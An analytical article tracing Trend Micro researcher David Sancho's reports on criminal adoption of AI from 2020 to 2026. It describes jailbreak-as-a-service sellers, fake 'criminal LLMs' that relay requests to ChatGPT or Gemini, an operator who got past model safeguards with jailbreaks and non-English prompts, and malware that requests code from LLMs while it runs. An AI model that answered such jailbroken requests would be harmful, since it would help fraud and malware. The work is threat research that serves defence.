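# David Sancho on how slowly criminals adopt AI, 2020 to 2026

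## Who David Sancho is and what his 2020 report found

David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, and several co-authors argue that criminals are slow to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) because they keep to cheap methods that already work and switch only when a new one clearly pays better. Many forecasts of AI-driven cybercrime instead assume that criminals will take up each new capability soon after it appears.

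Sancho joined Trend Micro in 2002 and has more than 27 years' experience in security, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *David Sancho*. He investigates malware (software written to do harm) and has contacts in police agencies in Southern Europe, according to Cyber Magazine's *David Sancho* (2025). He is a Senior Threat Researcher. His recent work carries the name TrendAI because Trend Micro (2026) announced on 23 March that its enterprise business would operate under that name.

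Much of Sancho's job is finding out what criminals sell to one another. He and his colleagues follow criminal markets, try out some of the products and work out what might come next. TrendAI's *David Sancho*, the company's page of his publications, lists 22 articles since late 2018, most of them written with colleagues, on subjects from malware for cash machines to the market in corrupt company insiders. Robert McArdle, who leads two of the company's threat research teams, said in Team Cymru's *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes*, "Criminals want an easy life." Sancho's most regular co-author on AI is Vincenzo Ciancaglini, an engineer with a doctorate from the French computing institute INRIA. Ciancaglini's earlier work included assessing new technologies for a travel software company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Vincenzo Ciancaglini*.

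Five reports carry the argument:

- 19 November 2020: Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol's *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ciancaglini, Craig Gibson and Sancho of Trend Micro, Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI, and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol
- 15 August 2023: *Hype vs. Reality*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini
- 8 May 2024: *Back to the Hype*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho
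- 30 July 2024: *Surging Hype*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini
- January 2026: *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Sancho and co-authors

UNICRI is the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, and Europol is the European Union's police agency. The general argument dates from the 2023 and 2024 reports. The company condenses it into three rules, which Hilt and McArdle present under the in-house name "Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption". Sancho, Ciancaglini and Salvatore Gariuolo returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with a shorter article, *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime*.

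An underground forum is a website or chat channel where criminals trade tools, services and advice. Much of that trade is crime-as-a-service, in which specialists build a tool and then sell or rent it to buyers who lack the skill to build their own. One capable developer can therefore spread a new AI technique to many unskilled customers, but an AI tool has to compete with the older tools on sale beside it. The argument is about people who commit crimes for money. Reasoning about cost applies less well to state-backed groups, meaning hackers who work for or with a government, because they have bigger budgets and more patience.

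### Two searches for malware that used AI

The 2020 report grew out of a question repeated in its conclusion: "Has anyone witnessed any examples of criminals abusing artificial intelligence?" The three organisations pooled what they knew and held a workshop in March 2020, with participants from bodies including a joint cybercrime taskforce and the International Criminal Court. They separated documented cases from guesses about the future, and counted both criminals who use AI as a tool and those who attack or trick other people's AI systems.

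The documented malware cases came from laboratories. One research team had built AVPASS, a program that infers how an antivirus engine recognises malicious Android apps and then disguises the apps accordingly. It got more than 5,000 samples past every scanner on VirusTotal, an online service that checks suspicious files. Researchers at IBM had built DeepLocker, which hides the identity of its target inside a neural network. Ordinary targeted malware checks whether it is on the right machine, and an analyst can find and read that check. DeepLocker instead feeds details of the machine, such as its location and software, into the network, and only the right details produce the key that decrypts the harmful part of the program. An analyst who runs it on a test machine can't learn what its target is or what it does.

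Techniques of this sort came from security researchers, so they don't prove that criminals were already taking steps towards AI, although Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol say they do. The three organisations also searched for actual criminal use of AI, and those searches are the most useful part of the report.

They began with VirusTotal's collection of files. Most people who build machine-learning systems (programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) start from a standard software package, which leaves recognisable text in the files. They wrote detection rules for three popular packages, TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner, and ran them over the collection. The PyTorch rule matched Python files containing the line "import torch", and the RapidMiner rule matched Java programs containing the product's name. They counted a matching file as malware only if at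 least two antivirus engines had detected it. Early searches turned up several files, but all were false alarms, and they found nothing after refining the rules.

They add that nobody can prove that such malware does not exist. A malware writer who scrambled the telltale text would have escaped detection, and so would a criminal who ran machine learning on a home computer, for instance to choose victims, and then sent them ordinary malware.

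The other search was for malware that used AI through cloud services. Such malware does not need to contain a neural network, because it can send data to a cloud service and receive the results. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and others sold AI services, such as image recognition and text analysis, at web addresses with a known pattern. The researchers listed these patterns and looked for them in two Trend Micro datasets, one on the behaviour of previously analysed malware and the other containing anonymised records of connections made by malicious software. Again, they found no trace of malware using these services.

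This time they offered two possible reasons. Using a cloud service at scale might cost the criminal too much, and without precautions it might also expose him. They give this only a couple of sentences before they recommend watching for such connections in future. The later reports use similar reasoning, in which the criminal weighs the bill and the chance of getting caught against whatever the technology would add. But in this report the authors were guessing, because they had no prices to compare and no explanations from criminals themselves.

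### What they found on the forums

Criminals were at least talking about AI on underground forums, though the 2020 report calls the number of topics "not significant yet". It then describes the topics that stood out.

The clearest commercial product was XEvil, a program that uses a neural network to solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-image puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Sellers on Russian forums rented it out for 4,000 rubles a week (about US$54) or 10,000 a month (about US$136). Anyone who wants to open thousands of fake accounts has to get past thousands of CAPTCHAs, and XEvil did this cheaply.

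Other sellers offered bots that posed as Spotify listeners, which artists or fraudsters could use to earn money from each play of a song. To avoid detection by Spotify, the bots connected through many addresses and mixed the promoted songs into playlists that resembled a person's tastes. On another forum, users discussed an Instagram bot that would swipe and tap like a person. There was also steady interest in "aimbots", which use image recognition to aim automatically in video games, including some with substantial prize money.

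The report's other evidence of criminal use is weaker. One post listed a tool that had learned from leaked passwords how people vary them ("hello123" becoming "h@llo123"), which made it better at guessing. Another advertised voice cloning from a five-second recording. A user of the darknet forum Torum asked how to get DeepExploit, an open-source tool that automates break-ins, to work with a standard hacking toolkit. A post from April 2019 pointed to cryptocurrency trading bots whose code had rarely been updated since. Several of these tools were public projects that anyone could download, and a question or link on a forum does little to show that anyone used them to commit a crime. The products for sale, XEvil and the Spotify bots, did old jobs more cheaply or less conspicuously.

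### Twenty pages of scenarios

About twenty of the report's pages describe crimes that might happen. The authors imagine self-driving cars circling endlessly inside a ring of "detour left" signs, hijacked delivery drones, bank data scientists who trade ahead of the models they built, and ransomware (which locks a victim's files and demands payment) that chooses its own targets. They acknowledge that these scenarios are speculative and use the word repeatedly.

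A few of the scenarios came closer to what criminals later tried. The authors discussed GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that is trained on a great deal of text and writes text and computer code on request. OpenAI had released it in June 2020, five months before the report came out. The authors expected such systems to help criminals write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in less common languages, imitate a chief executive's style, and produce working code for people who could not program. They thought GPT-3 might be "the next deepfake" in its impact. They also foresaw trouble for the "know your customer" (KYC) check, which a bank uses to confirm a person's identity before opening an account, and mentioned anecdotal cases in which attackers had altered a live video stream to insert a fake identity document.

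In this part of the report, the authors describe cases where cost favours adopting AI. An email scammer's one considerable expense, they point out, is staff, who have to spend hours persuading each victim. Software that handled the first three exchanges would free staff to work on people who had already shown themselves gullible. The authors apply similar reasoning to crime-as-a-service, where a seller can recover AI's large initial outlay on expertise and data by serving many customers. Weighing costs therefore makes criminals slow to adopt AI where the old method is cheap, but possibly quick where AI replaces expensive labour.

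### Why so few criminals used deepfakes

The report ends with a long case study of deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. Deepfakes had been around since late 2017, and the authors were surprised at how few criminals had used them. In September 2019, the firm Deeptrace counted 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

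There were exceptions, chiefly in audio. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a caller imitated his chief executive's voice. Symantec, another security company, knew of three successful voice frauds, including that one. That is very few compared with ordinary business email fraud, in which the criminal writes to the accounts department in the boss's name.

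The authors suggest three reasons for the low uptake:

1. Fakes do not last. Somebody usually exposes a false video within a short time, so that the shock soon wears off.
2. A convincing video took real skill, even with ready-made software, and criminals would have struggled to find the data scientists. Cruder fakes needed less skill but were easier to spot.
3. Existing methods were probably more effective, easier to use, cheaper and quicker.

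The third reason became the core of the later argument, and it applies to much more than deepfakes. If an old fraud still makes money, a new one has to beat it on cost and effort. The authors call all three "potential reasons" and give no figures to support them. In note 160 they credit the list to "Criminal Misuse of AI and Deepfakes", a joint event that Europol, Trend Micro and UNICRI held in The Hague on 3 March 2020. The idea therefore can't be attributed to Sancho in particular, or even to Trend Micro.

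They also warned that these reasons might not last. As the tools improved and spread, criminals would need less skill, and deepfakes might become a more effective way to attack. By 2026, Sancho was telling Techzine, in *Identity has become malleable for cyber attackers*, that affordable tools could now produce convincing fakes.

The 2020 report contains the beginnings of the later view but does not state it in full. It does not combine its remarks about cloud services and deepfakes into a general rule about how criminals adopt technology. Its general statements tend to suggest that criminals adopt technology quickly. The introduction describes criminals as "swiftly integrating new technologies", and the conclusion calls it safe to assume that cybercriminals will progressively work AI into their attacks. The press release from UNICRI (2020) went further. In it, Martin Roesler, then head of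 forward-looking threat research at Trend Micro, said that "cybercriminals have always been early adopters of the latest technology" and that AI was no different.

Sancho's own nearest public remarks date from November 2019, when he presented Trend Micro's predictions for the coming year to the Spanish press. Newsbook's *Trend Micro desgrana las amenazas que vienen* (2019) reports the company's forecast that deepfakes would be the next frontier of business fraud, moving from fake pornography to the manipulation of companies' financial transactions. The forecast did not cover how slowly criminals might adopt them. By 14 November 2023, the emphasis had publicly shifted to that slowness. McArdle, who had managed the 2020 report for Trend Micro, gave a conference speech that day, and Philstar Tech (2023) reported his view that criminals do not keep pace with the speed of innovation because they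 "think short-term and easy".

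## Why criminals adopt AI slowly, as argued in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer much of the press expected criminals to do serious harm with it. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded in *Hype vs. Reality* that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) had not disrupted the criminal underground the way it had disrupted the technology industry.

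They based this on what people were posting in underground forums. Hack Forums, an English-language site, had opened a section called "Dark AI", so there was plenty of interest, but most of the talk there was about getting round ChatGPT's restrictions or finding a criminal alternative to it. Malware writers were asking ChatGPT for pieces of code and building them into their programs. On another forum, Cracked.io, a seller advertised a bot for the music site SoundCloud and said that ChatGPT had written almost all of it in pieces, which the seller then assembled. On 17 April 2023 the maker of GoMailPro, a program that criminals use to send spam, announced that customers could now use ChatGPT inside it to draft their messages. Forum members also traded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a commercial model to answer requests it is meant to refuse, and users kept writing new ones as OpenAI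 disabled the old ones.

Hardly any criminals wanted to build a model. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no meaningful discussion of Llama or Falcon, models published for others to adapt, or of image generators such as Midjourney. They thought this was because ChatGPT already worked well enough for criminals' needs. They repeated the 2020 report's point that convincing video deepfakes took too much skilled work, and added that no criminal business earned enough from deepfakes to pay for that work.

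Forum posts are good evidence of what ordinary buyers and sellers care about, but weaker evidence about skilled groups that keep their plans private. Some of these posts were also advertisements.

### The three rules

In May 2024 the two researchers reported that little had changed, and this time they offered a general explanation. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024) contains three rules about criminals who work for money:

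1. Criminals want an easy life. They try to earn a given amount with as little effort as possible, and they keep the risk low compared with the reward, because the risk includes prison.
2. A new technology has to be better than the existing tools, not merely good. Criminals take it up only if it returns more than what already works for them.
3. Criminals favour evolution over revolution. Anything unknown adds risk, so they change a working method bit by bit and seldom replace it.

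The second rule follows from the first because someone who wants money for little effort is worse off switching to a tool that works only as well as the old one, since learning it takes time. The third rule follows from the wish to keep risk low, but it also assumes that criminals dislike uncertainty itself. Someone who cared only about average results wouldn't mind an unknown risk that might turn out to be smaller than feared. Criminals have good reason to mind, since one arrest can end the business. They also know roughly how dangerous the old method is from years of using it, and nobody has that experience with the new one.

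McArdle has supported the rules with older cases. When household devices began to go online, some security researchers predicted that criminals would lock people's smart televisions and demand a ransom. But victims could simply reset the television, as McArdle explained to Team Cymru. Criminals instead treated the devices as small computers and used them in bulk to disguise their traffic or knock websites offline. McArdle's other case is ransomware. In The CyberWire's *How does AI change the economics of cybercrime?* (2026), he argued that it had "killed innovation" for a time, because a gang making a million a month had no reason to try a cleverer but untested attack. In his view, researchers who predict new attacks often think like hackers, who care about what is technically possible, when they should ask what would make more money. McArdle chose these cases with hindsight, so they illustrate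 the rules without testing them.

The three rules are the team's rather than Sancho's own. McArdle presented them at a Dublin conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Outpace Attackers in AI Adoption* (2024). In a conference speech in November 2023, he had already predicted that many attacks in the coming years would look very similar to those of the previous two, according to Solano's *Cybercrime is all about evolution, not revolution* (2023). Agreement between McArdle and Sancho is therefore not independent confirmation.

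Hilt and McArdle treat the three rules as conditions, and expect criminals to adopt a technology quickly when it meets all of them at once.

### A worked example

The rules can be written as a simple comparison. A criminal changes method when:

**new return − new cost − new expected loss > old return − old cost − old expected loss**

The return is the money a method brings in. The cost includes effort as well as money. The expected loss is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss if caught. Ciancaglini and Sancho did not put the rules in this form, and the figures below are invented for illustration. They describe one month for a phishing gang that would lose US$300,000 if the police caught it.

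| Method | Return (US$) | Cost (US$) | Chance of getting caught | Expected loss (US$) | Left over (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the emails by hand, as now | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Train a criminal model | 26,000 | 9,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Rent a jailbroken commercial model | 24,000 | 4,100 | 1.2% | 3,600 | 16,300 |

Training a model brings in the most money, but after costs it leaves the gang worse off than if it had kept writing emails by hand. Renting is the best choice. Training would beat handwritten emails if its total cost fell below US$7,000, but it would have to cost less than US$3,700 to beat renting, because a new tool has to beat every other option, including other new tools.

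The 1.2% chance of getting caught while renting is only the gang's guess. If the real figure were 3%, the expected loss would rise to US$9,000 and the gang would keep US$10,900, less than it makes now. Renting is more profitable only if the risk is below 2.3%. A gang that can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 3% might sensibly wait for others to try it first.

A formula like this can explain almost anything after the event, because it infers whether a tool paid from whether criminals adopted it. Ciancaglini and Sancho report what criminal AI tools cost, but not how much criminals earn with them or how often the police catch the users. Even without those figures, the rules imply that criminals should add cheap improvements to existing methods before they try new ones, and should rent before they build. The market in criminal LLMs gives some idea of whether they do.

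### From WormGPT to rented jailbreaks

A criminal LLM is a chatbot sold to criminals as free of safety limits, whether or not it runs on its own model. WormGPT was the best known. Its author announced the project on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it that June for €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation. He insisted that it was not just a jailbroken ChatGPT, and told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had trained GPT-J 6B, a model anyone could download. On 8 August 2023 he stopped selling it and blamed the publicity. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums.

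WormGPT may not even have been a custom model. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a forum user who claimed in May 2025 that it had merely passed its customers' requests to ChatGPT along with a jailbreak. The user gave no proof, but the evidence for a custom model is largely the seller's own claims.

Imitators soon appeared. On 22 July 2023 a Telegram channel called "Cashflow Cartel" began to advertise an unnamed AI service for US$90 a month, and within a week it was offering four named products:

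- FraudGPT, at US$90 a month
- DarkBARD, at US$100 a month
- DarkBERT, at US$110 a month
- DarkGPT, at US$200 for life

All four had vanished from the channel before the 2023 report came out. Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of them was a new model, because WormGPT had taken months to develop, while these four products appeared at the same time. The only evidence that they worked was promotional material and demonstration videos. The researchers suspected that the services sent customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts.

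Evil-GPT, which appeared on 9 August at US$10, was easier to judge. Someone who claimed to have tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, the code that lets a program use OpenAI's models, so it was probably ChatGPT with a different interface. Another forum user pointed out that it might still be a bargain at US$10 if it came with somebody else's key and a working jailbreak.

By May 2024 the researchers had found no successor to WormGPT, but they had found several sellers of what they called jailbreak-as-a-service, which meant paid, anonymous access to a commercial model that the seller keeps jailbroken. The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT were open about this. The seller of BlackhatGPT claimed to have a new model and published videos of it writing malicious code. When the researchers connected to a web address visible in one video, they found only a page that sent a jailbreaking prompt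 to OpenAI. This is stronger evidence than most in the two reports because the researchers checked the product instead of relying on the advertisement. They still listed FraudGPT as a possible scam.

Sancho and Ciancaglini had partly predicted this in 2023. They expected sellers to offer ChatGPT already jailbroken, possibly with a VPN (a service that hides the user's internet address) and an anonymous account. The forecast was correct, though modest, because they had already seen early versions.

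The May 2024 report attributes criminals' preference for renting AI models over building their own to the high cost, in computing and staff, of training a foundation model from scratch. A foundation model is a large general model on which others build. Cost can't be the full reason, because WormGPT's author, by his own account, started from an existing foundation model, which costs far less. Quality probably mattered more. A criminal who adapts a small free model still has a small model, while one who rents ChatGPT benefits from everything OpenAI has spent on it.

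Criminals also make this argument. Dupont and colleagues studied 163 forum conversations from the first seven months of 2025. One participant told others to stop recommending models run at home, saying they would never have even 1% of the speed and power of commercial ones. Another thought that training a malware-writing model on a single gaming graphics card would take "months to years". Access to commercial models could also be cheap. One seller was offering Google accounts with a US$250-a-month AI subscription for US$80 each. Other users preferred models they could run at home, but mainly because these had fewer restrictions and nobody could watch what they typed.

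Criminals also rent through middlemen because they fear being watched. Ciancaglini and Sancho presented their findings at the RSA Conference, a large security event, in the same week as the May 2024 report. In SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), they explained that criminals avoid using ChatGPT directly because OpenAI could trace them. Microsoft and OpenAI had already shown that they could profile state-backed groups from their questions and internet addresses. Ordinary criminals are harder to profile because they send fewer questions, but it is still possible. Dupont and colleagues quote a poster on the forum XSS who advised members to imagine, whenever they opened a chat with an AI, that they were sitting in a police investigator's office. Using a middleman is risky too, and some users worried that sellers of criminal AI tools would steal their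 data or were running a police trap.

OpenAI's countermeasures helped sellers of jailbreak services. Anyone could copy a jailbreak from a forum for free, but it might stop working after the next update, so customers paid a service to keep up with the changes.

### "Same pace" or lagging behind?

The two reports describe the speed of adoption differently. In 2023 Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that criminal advances in AI were "moving at the same pace as in every other industry". They thought ChatGPT had made as much difference to criminals as to legitimate programmers, and had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, because people could now produce malware without knowing how to code, and could write convincing scams in languages they didn't speak.

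In the May 2024 report, they recalled that they had described criminals' adoption of AI as "rather conservative", and said that criminals were behind their counterparts in industry. They told SecurityWeek that criminals were "lagging way, way behind". Trend Micro's marketing did not always match this view. Between the two reports, the company's *Proliferation of AI-driven Attacks Anticipated in 2024* (2023) warned of a "coming tsunami" of AI-assisted scams and identity theft.

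The two verdicts could both be right if criminals were slow compared with the pace at which AI companies released new models, because most industries were slow by that standard too. But "behind industry" is a different claim, and the researchers had no measurement to support it. The May 2024 report's only adoption figure, that up to 92% of software developers were using LLMs, appears in a passage about how similarly criminals used them.

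Much of the confusion comes from treating invention and use as one thing. Criminals built almost no models and produced none of the advanced AI malware that the press had feared, but they were much quicker to use what others had built. GoMailPro's maker announced its ChatGPT feature less than five months after ChatGPT came out, which would be quick for a legitimate software company. The May 2024 report describes translation as one of the most disruptive features for criminals, because it let some groups reach victims whose language they did not speak. The three rules explain both patterns, since building a model is expensive and uncertain, while adding ChatGPT to a spam program is neither. They therefore support a narrower claim than "criminals adopt AI slowly".

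Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, make a similar distinction. They argue that the underground rarely creates new technology, because it lacks the money and research skills, but is good at adapting mature technology from elsewhere. They collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and analysed about 3,200 by hand. Most of the adoption they found was of mainstream products. People who discussed criminal LLMs were mostly asking for free access, speculating about the future or complaining that the code didn't work. These findings are good independent support for what Sancho and Ciancaglini had reported about building and buying models.

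The study by Hughes and colleagues does not support the 2023 report's claim about the barrier to entry. It found that AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. Beginners gained little from the tools because they could already use ready-made scripts that worked better, as one could have predicted from Trend Micro's second rule. The 2023 report in effect compares a beginner who has ChatGPT with a beginner who has nothing, but beginners on these forums already had plenty of finished tools to copy or buy, so a chatbot would help them only if it worked better than those tools.

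The evidence is not conclusive. Dupont and colleagues point out that the forum members in their sample may keep their most valuable methods private. One of the programmers they quote said AI had made it a little easier to write scripts and phishing emails, but good malware still required advanced technical knowledge.

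## What changed between mid-2024 and 2026

PYMNTS covered the May 2024 report in *Criminals’ Adoption of AI Remains Cautious, Report Finds*, writing that criminals had been slow to embrace AI. Less than twelve weeks later, on 30 July, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in *Surging Hype* that criminal abuse of generative AI was developing "at a blazing pace".

Their findings about chatbots were much less dramatic. Demand for criminal LLMs was growing "slowly but steadily", and the researchers had yet to see a real one. Most advertisements were for jailbreak services or scams. WormGPT and DarkBERT were on sale again. WormGPT now came in "original", "advanced" and "ultimate" versions, but the sellers did not explain how they differed. DarkGemini and TorGPT could handle pictures, but the market for criminal image generators was moving more slowly than the rest. The researchers suggested that criminals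 might be using ordinary image generators such as Stable Diffusion or DALL-E.

The new WormGPT and DarkBERT came with an optional "Siri kit", which they assumed was voice control. If confirmed, they wrote, this would be the first time these criminals had out-innovated real companies. A line in an advertisement is weak evidence for that claim, and they had just compared the feature to two voice-operated gadgets that legitimate companies had already launched.

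Deepfake tools changed fastest. Sancho and Ciancaglini describe several new products for sale. Deepfake 3D Pro turned a photograph into a talking figure, and SwapFace replaced the user's face during a live video call. Avatar AI VideoCallSpoofer built a 3D face from one picture and made it follow an actor's movements. The researchers concluded that deepfake tools had become considerably more sophisticated within weeks, but they relied on advertisements and demonstration videos, and added the caution "if their advertisements are to be believed". The "blazing pace" therefore refers to what sellers were offering, and gives little indication of how many criminals were buying.

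### Deepfakes get cheaper

In 2023 Ciancaglini and Sancho expected fake voices to spread before fake video, which then cost too much to make. By May 2024 they had found sellers charging from US$10 for an image to US$500 for a minute of video, and some who offered to bypass KYC checks. In January 2026 they reported in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that some services were free. They also mentioned US$5 bots that "undress" people in photographs, and KYC bypass services that come with tutorials and customer support.

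The price of video affects which targets are worth attacking. If a scammer needs a separate one-minute video for each target, and one target in fifty pays (an invented figure), video at US$500 a minute costs US$25,000 per success. At that price, only a target as rich as a company's finance department is worth attacking. If the video is free, so is a family that can pay US$2,000. The high price mattered less to scammers who could show the same fake celebrity endorsement to thousands of people.

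The two prices are for different products. US$500 was the top price for made-to-order video, and a free tool may produce something much worse. Falling prices might also mean that sellers were struggling to find customers. But Ciancaglini and Sancho describe crimes that cheap fakes would make profitable. In "virtual kidnapping", a caller plays a cloned voice of the victim's child or spouse in distress and demands a ransom. A few seconds of audio from social media are enough to make the clone. Sextortion used to require a real intimate picture, but criminals can now make a fake one from an ordinary photograph. This puts teenagers who post pictures of themselves at particular risk.

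The spread of deepfakes is consistent with the three rules, which allow for quick adoption once a tool pays better than the alternatives. The evidence would have counted against the rules if ordinary criminals had bought expensive fakes in large numbers in 2020 or ignored free ones in 2025.

This is only weak support, however. The rules set no price below which criminals would adopt deepfakes, so adoption in almost any year would have fitted them. The January 2026 report also doesn't count deepfake crimes or compare their profits with those of older frauds. And the rules were little help in predicting how long the delay would last. A bank that left its video identity checks unchanged because of the 2023 report would have faced sellers of KYC bypasses within a year.

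The rule that criminals prefer evolution to revolution fits the mid-2024 report less well. In it, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that deepfakes "do not just improve old tricks but enable new original scams". Their main real-world example was a February 2024 fraud in which a finance worker sent US$25 million to criminals after a video call with faked colleagues. This was a new way to commit an old fraud, impersonating the boss. In the January 2026 report, Sancho and Ciancaglini call virtual kidnapping an enhanced version of the "stranded traveler" scam, in which someone pretends to be a relative in trouble abroad.

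The expectation that voice would come first has held up fairly well. In early 2026 Sancho told Techzine that voice phishing was "extremely mature" and cost criminals almost nothing to set up, and the article describes fake video as less advanced but still dangerous. Ciancaglini and Sancho were unsure how soon criminals would use Sora, OpenAI's system for making video from text. It needed a lot of computing power, and the major platforms restricted its use and watermarked the results. The two researchers expected these obstacles to be temporary.

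### "Industrialization" with an "incremental" outlook

In the January 2026 report, Ciancaglini and Sancho write that criminal AI has moved "decisively from experimentation to industrialization". This seems at odds with their outlook for 2026, which they describe as "not apocalyptic; it's incremental". They expect steady refinement of existing tools, with no sudden explosion.

The two claims are compatible if "industrialization" refers to how the trade is organised, because a market can become more dependable without its products becoming much more powerful. In 2023 a buyer might pay for a criminal chatbot whose seller vanished a week later. By the end of 2025 a few sellers had stayed in business, and a buyer could rent a service and expect it to keep working.

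Some of the report's other language is harder to defend. It says the barrier to entry "has collapsed", although the large forum study by Hughes and colleagues found that beginners gained little from AI coding tools. It tells AI companies that criminals benefit from every dollar of announced safety research "within weeks", but offers no measurement to support this. It also says its mid-2024 predecessor documented a surge in "both capability and adoption", when that report had described demand for criminal LLMs as growing slowly.

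Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that new chatbot names still appeared, but no longer every week. Many sellers had borrowed the WormGPT name, and one website used a version of it to seek money for a "next-generation unconstrained LLM". The site claimed to have raised more than US$3 million from 147 investors. Ciancaglini and Sancho could not confirm this and suspected it might be another deception. DevilGPT was mainly a collection of links to AI tools. KawaiiGPT, which anyone could download free, passed its users' requests to commercial models such as DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

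The most detailed case is Xanthorox, a service that cost US$300 a month. Its operator, who had reportedly fallen out with one of the groups using the WormGPT name, offered a chatbot and a separate coding assistant. He insisted that his uncensored model ran on his own machines. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo examined the chatbot in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* (November 2025) and found strong evidence that the service was using one or more mainstream models, from Google or a similar company, and hiding where it sent customers' requests. The following January they went further and called it a fine-tuned Gemini model, meaning one adapted with extra training.

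Xanthorox is useful evidence because its seller had a strong incentive to build his own model if he could. Customers worried about surveillance would pay for a powerful model that no AI company could monitor. Anyone could download an uncensored model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and run it on a private computer, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that none was as powerful as Xanthorox. The seller apparently found it easier to claim independence from AI companies than to achieve it. By the end of 2025, the researchers still knew of no home-grown criminal model running on criminals' own equipment.

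The whole trade therefore depends on the companies it exploits. If Google or OpenAI learned to stop jailbreaks reliably, the sellers would have to fall back on weaker models. The authors think the main question is how long AI companies can keep ahead of the people who write jailbreaks.

In May 2026 Trend Micro found the exposed files of a person working alone who used AI to run an influence operation. This person had bypassed the safety controls of leading models by using jailbreaks and writing in languages other than English. The researchers concluded that AI had drastically cut the resources such an operation needs. However, the person had cracked only 29 administrator accounts on WordPress websites, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. These crimes were serious for the victims, but an ordinary criminal could have committed them without AI.

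### Malware that calls an AI model while it runs

In 2020 the researchers looked for malware that used AI through cloud services and found none. By the end of 2025 they could list five malware families that request code from an AI model while running on a victim's computer. Ordinary malware contains all its instructions, which antivirus companies can learn to recognise, but malware that requests new code each time may look different on every machine.

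| Malware | Made public | What it asks the model for | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | July 2025 | Code to find and steal files | Probably APT28, a Russian state-backed group |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | Ransomware | Matches a university experiment |
| MalTerminal | September 2025 | Ransomware or remote-control code | Unknown |
| PromptFlux | November 2025 | Code to disguise itself | Unknown; apparently still in testing |
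| QuietVault | November 2025 | Code to search for more data to steal | Unknown |

Under the heading "AI malware is already here", Ciancaglini and Sancho list real examples, but these contain little evidence of ordinary criminals using such malware. Ukrainian state agencies received LameHug, which the country's computer emergency team linked to APT28 with "moderate" confidence. PromptLock caused alarm when the security company ESET announced it, but two days later researchers at New York University published a paper describing the same program as their own proof of concept. Ciancaglini and Sancho leave open whether criminals had used that work as a model. Parts of PromptFlux were still switched off when Google found it.

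MalTerminal is the most interesting of the five because of its age. It relies on a service that OpenAI had marked for retirement in November 2023, so the authors assume it was written before then. If they are right, the idea was available within a year of ChatGPT's release and had not caught on two years later. But researchers took almost two years to notice MalTerminal, and they may have missed others.

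The authors doubt that such malware will spread, mainly because it needs a key to use a commercial model, and the AI company will cancel the key as soon as it discovers the attacks. Every copy that depends on the key then loses its AI feature at once. A criminal could keep supplying new keys, but the company would then look harder for suspicious requests.

PromptLock avoids the problem by downloading a whole model to the victim's computer. The model is 11 gigabytes, so infecting a thousand machines would mean downloading 11 terabytes, which somebody would probably notice.

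The other difficulty is that a model does not write the same code every time. Someone who controls a hundred infected computers usually wants all of them to do the same thing. If each one gets its own code from a model, some programs will fail to run and others will behave differently, so the attack may only partly work. Code written and tested in advance does not have this problem. The authors therefore expect criminals to use the technique, if at all, as an optional extra in otherwise conventional malware or in small attacks on chosen targets.

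These reasons are good, but some may not last. Better models will make fewer coding mistakes, and smaller ones will be easier to download without attracting attention. Cancelling keys works only against malware that depends on a company's servers. These doubts are therefore strongest for malware that uses commercial models, and the authors acknowledge that the technique could become mainstream if malware writers overcome the obstacles.

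Events in the following months did not contradict Ciancaglini and Sancho. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google's Mandiant security unit saw this kind of malware "beginning to appear" and had found versions of it in Russian government-backed attacks on Ukraine. Those versions may well include LameHug, and attacks by state-backed groups are weak evidence about ordinary criminals. Ciancaglini and Sancho made the same point about a suspected Chinese espionage campaign that had used Anthropic's Claude.

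### Sancho's statements in 2026

When the January report came out, Sancho gave the press a more urgent version of its message. He said organisations should be "preparing for AI-assisted attacks as a baseline condition rather than an emerging anomaly" (quoted in Tarre, 2026, *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow*). He added that deepfake fraud, identity abuse and AI-supported malware were "no longer fringe threats".

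This is a clear change from May 2024, when he and Ciancaglini stressed how far criminals lagged behind. But by "baseline condition" Sancho was advising people what to prepare for, not claiming that most attacks use AI or that those attacks are more advanced. In the same statement he repeated that there would be no sudden explosion, and argued that such "quiet progress" makes criminal networks harder to disrupt. The weakest part of the statement is the mention of AI-supported malware, if he meant malware that queries a model, because his own report had just explained why that kind would probably stay rare.

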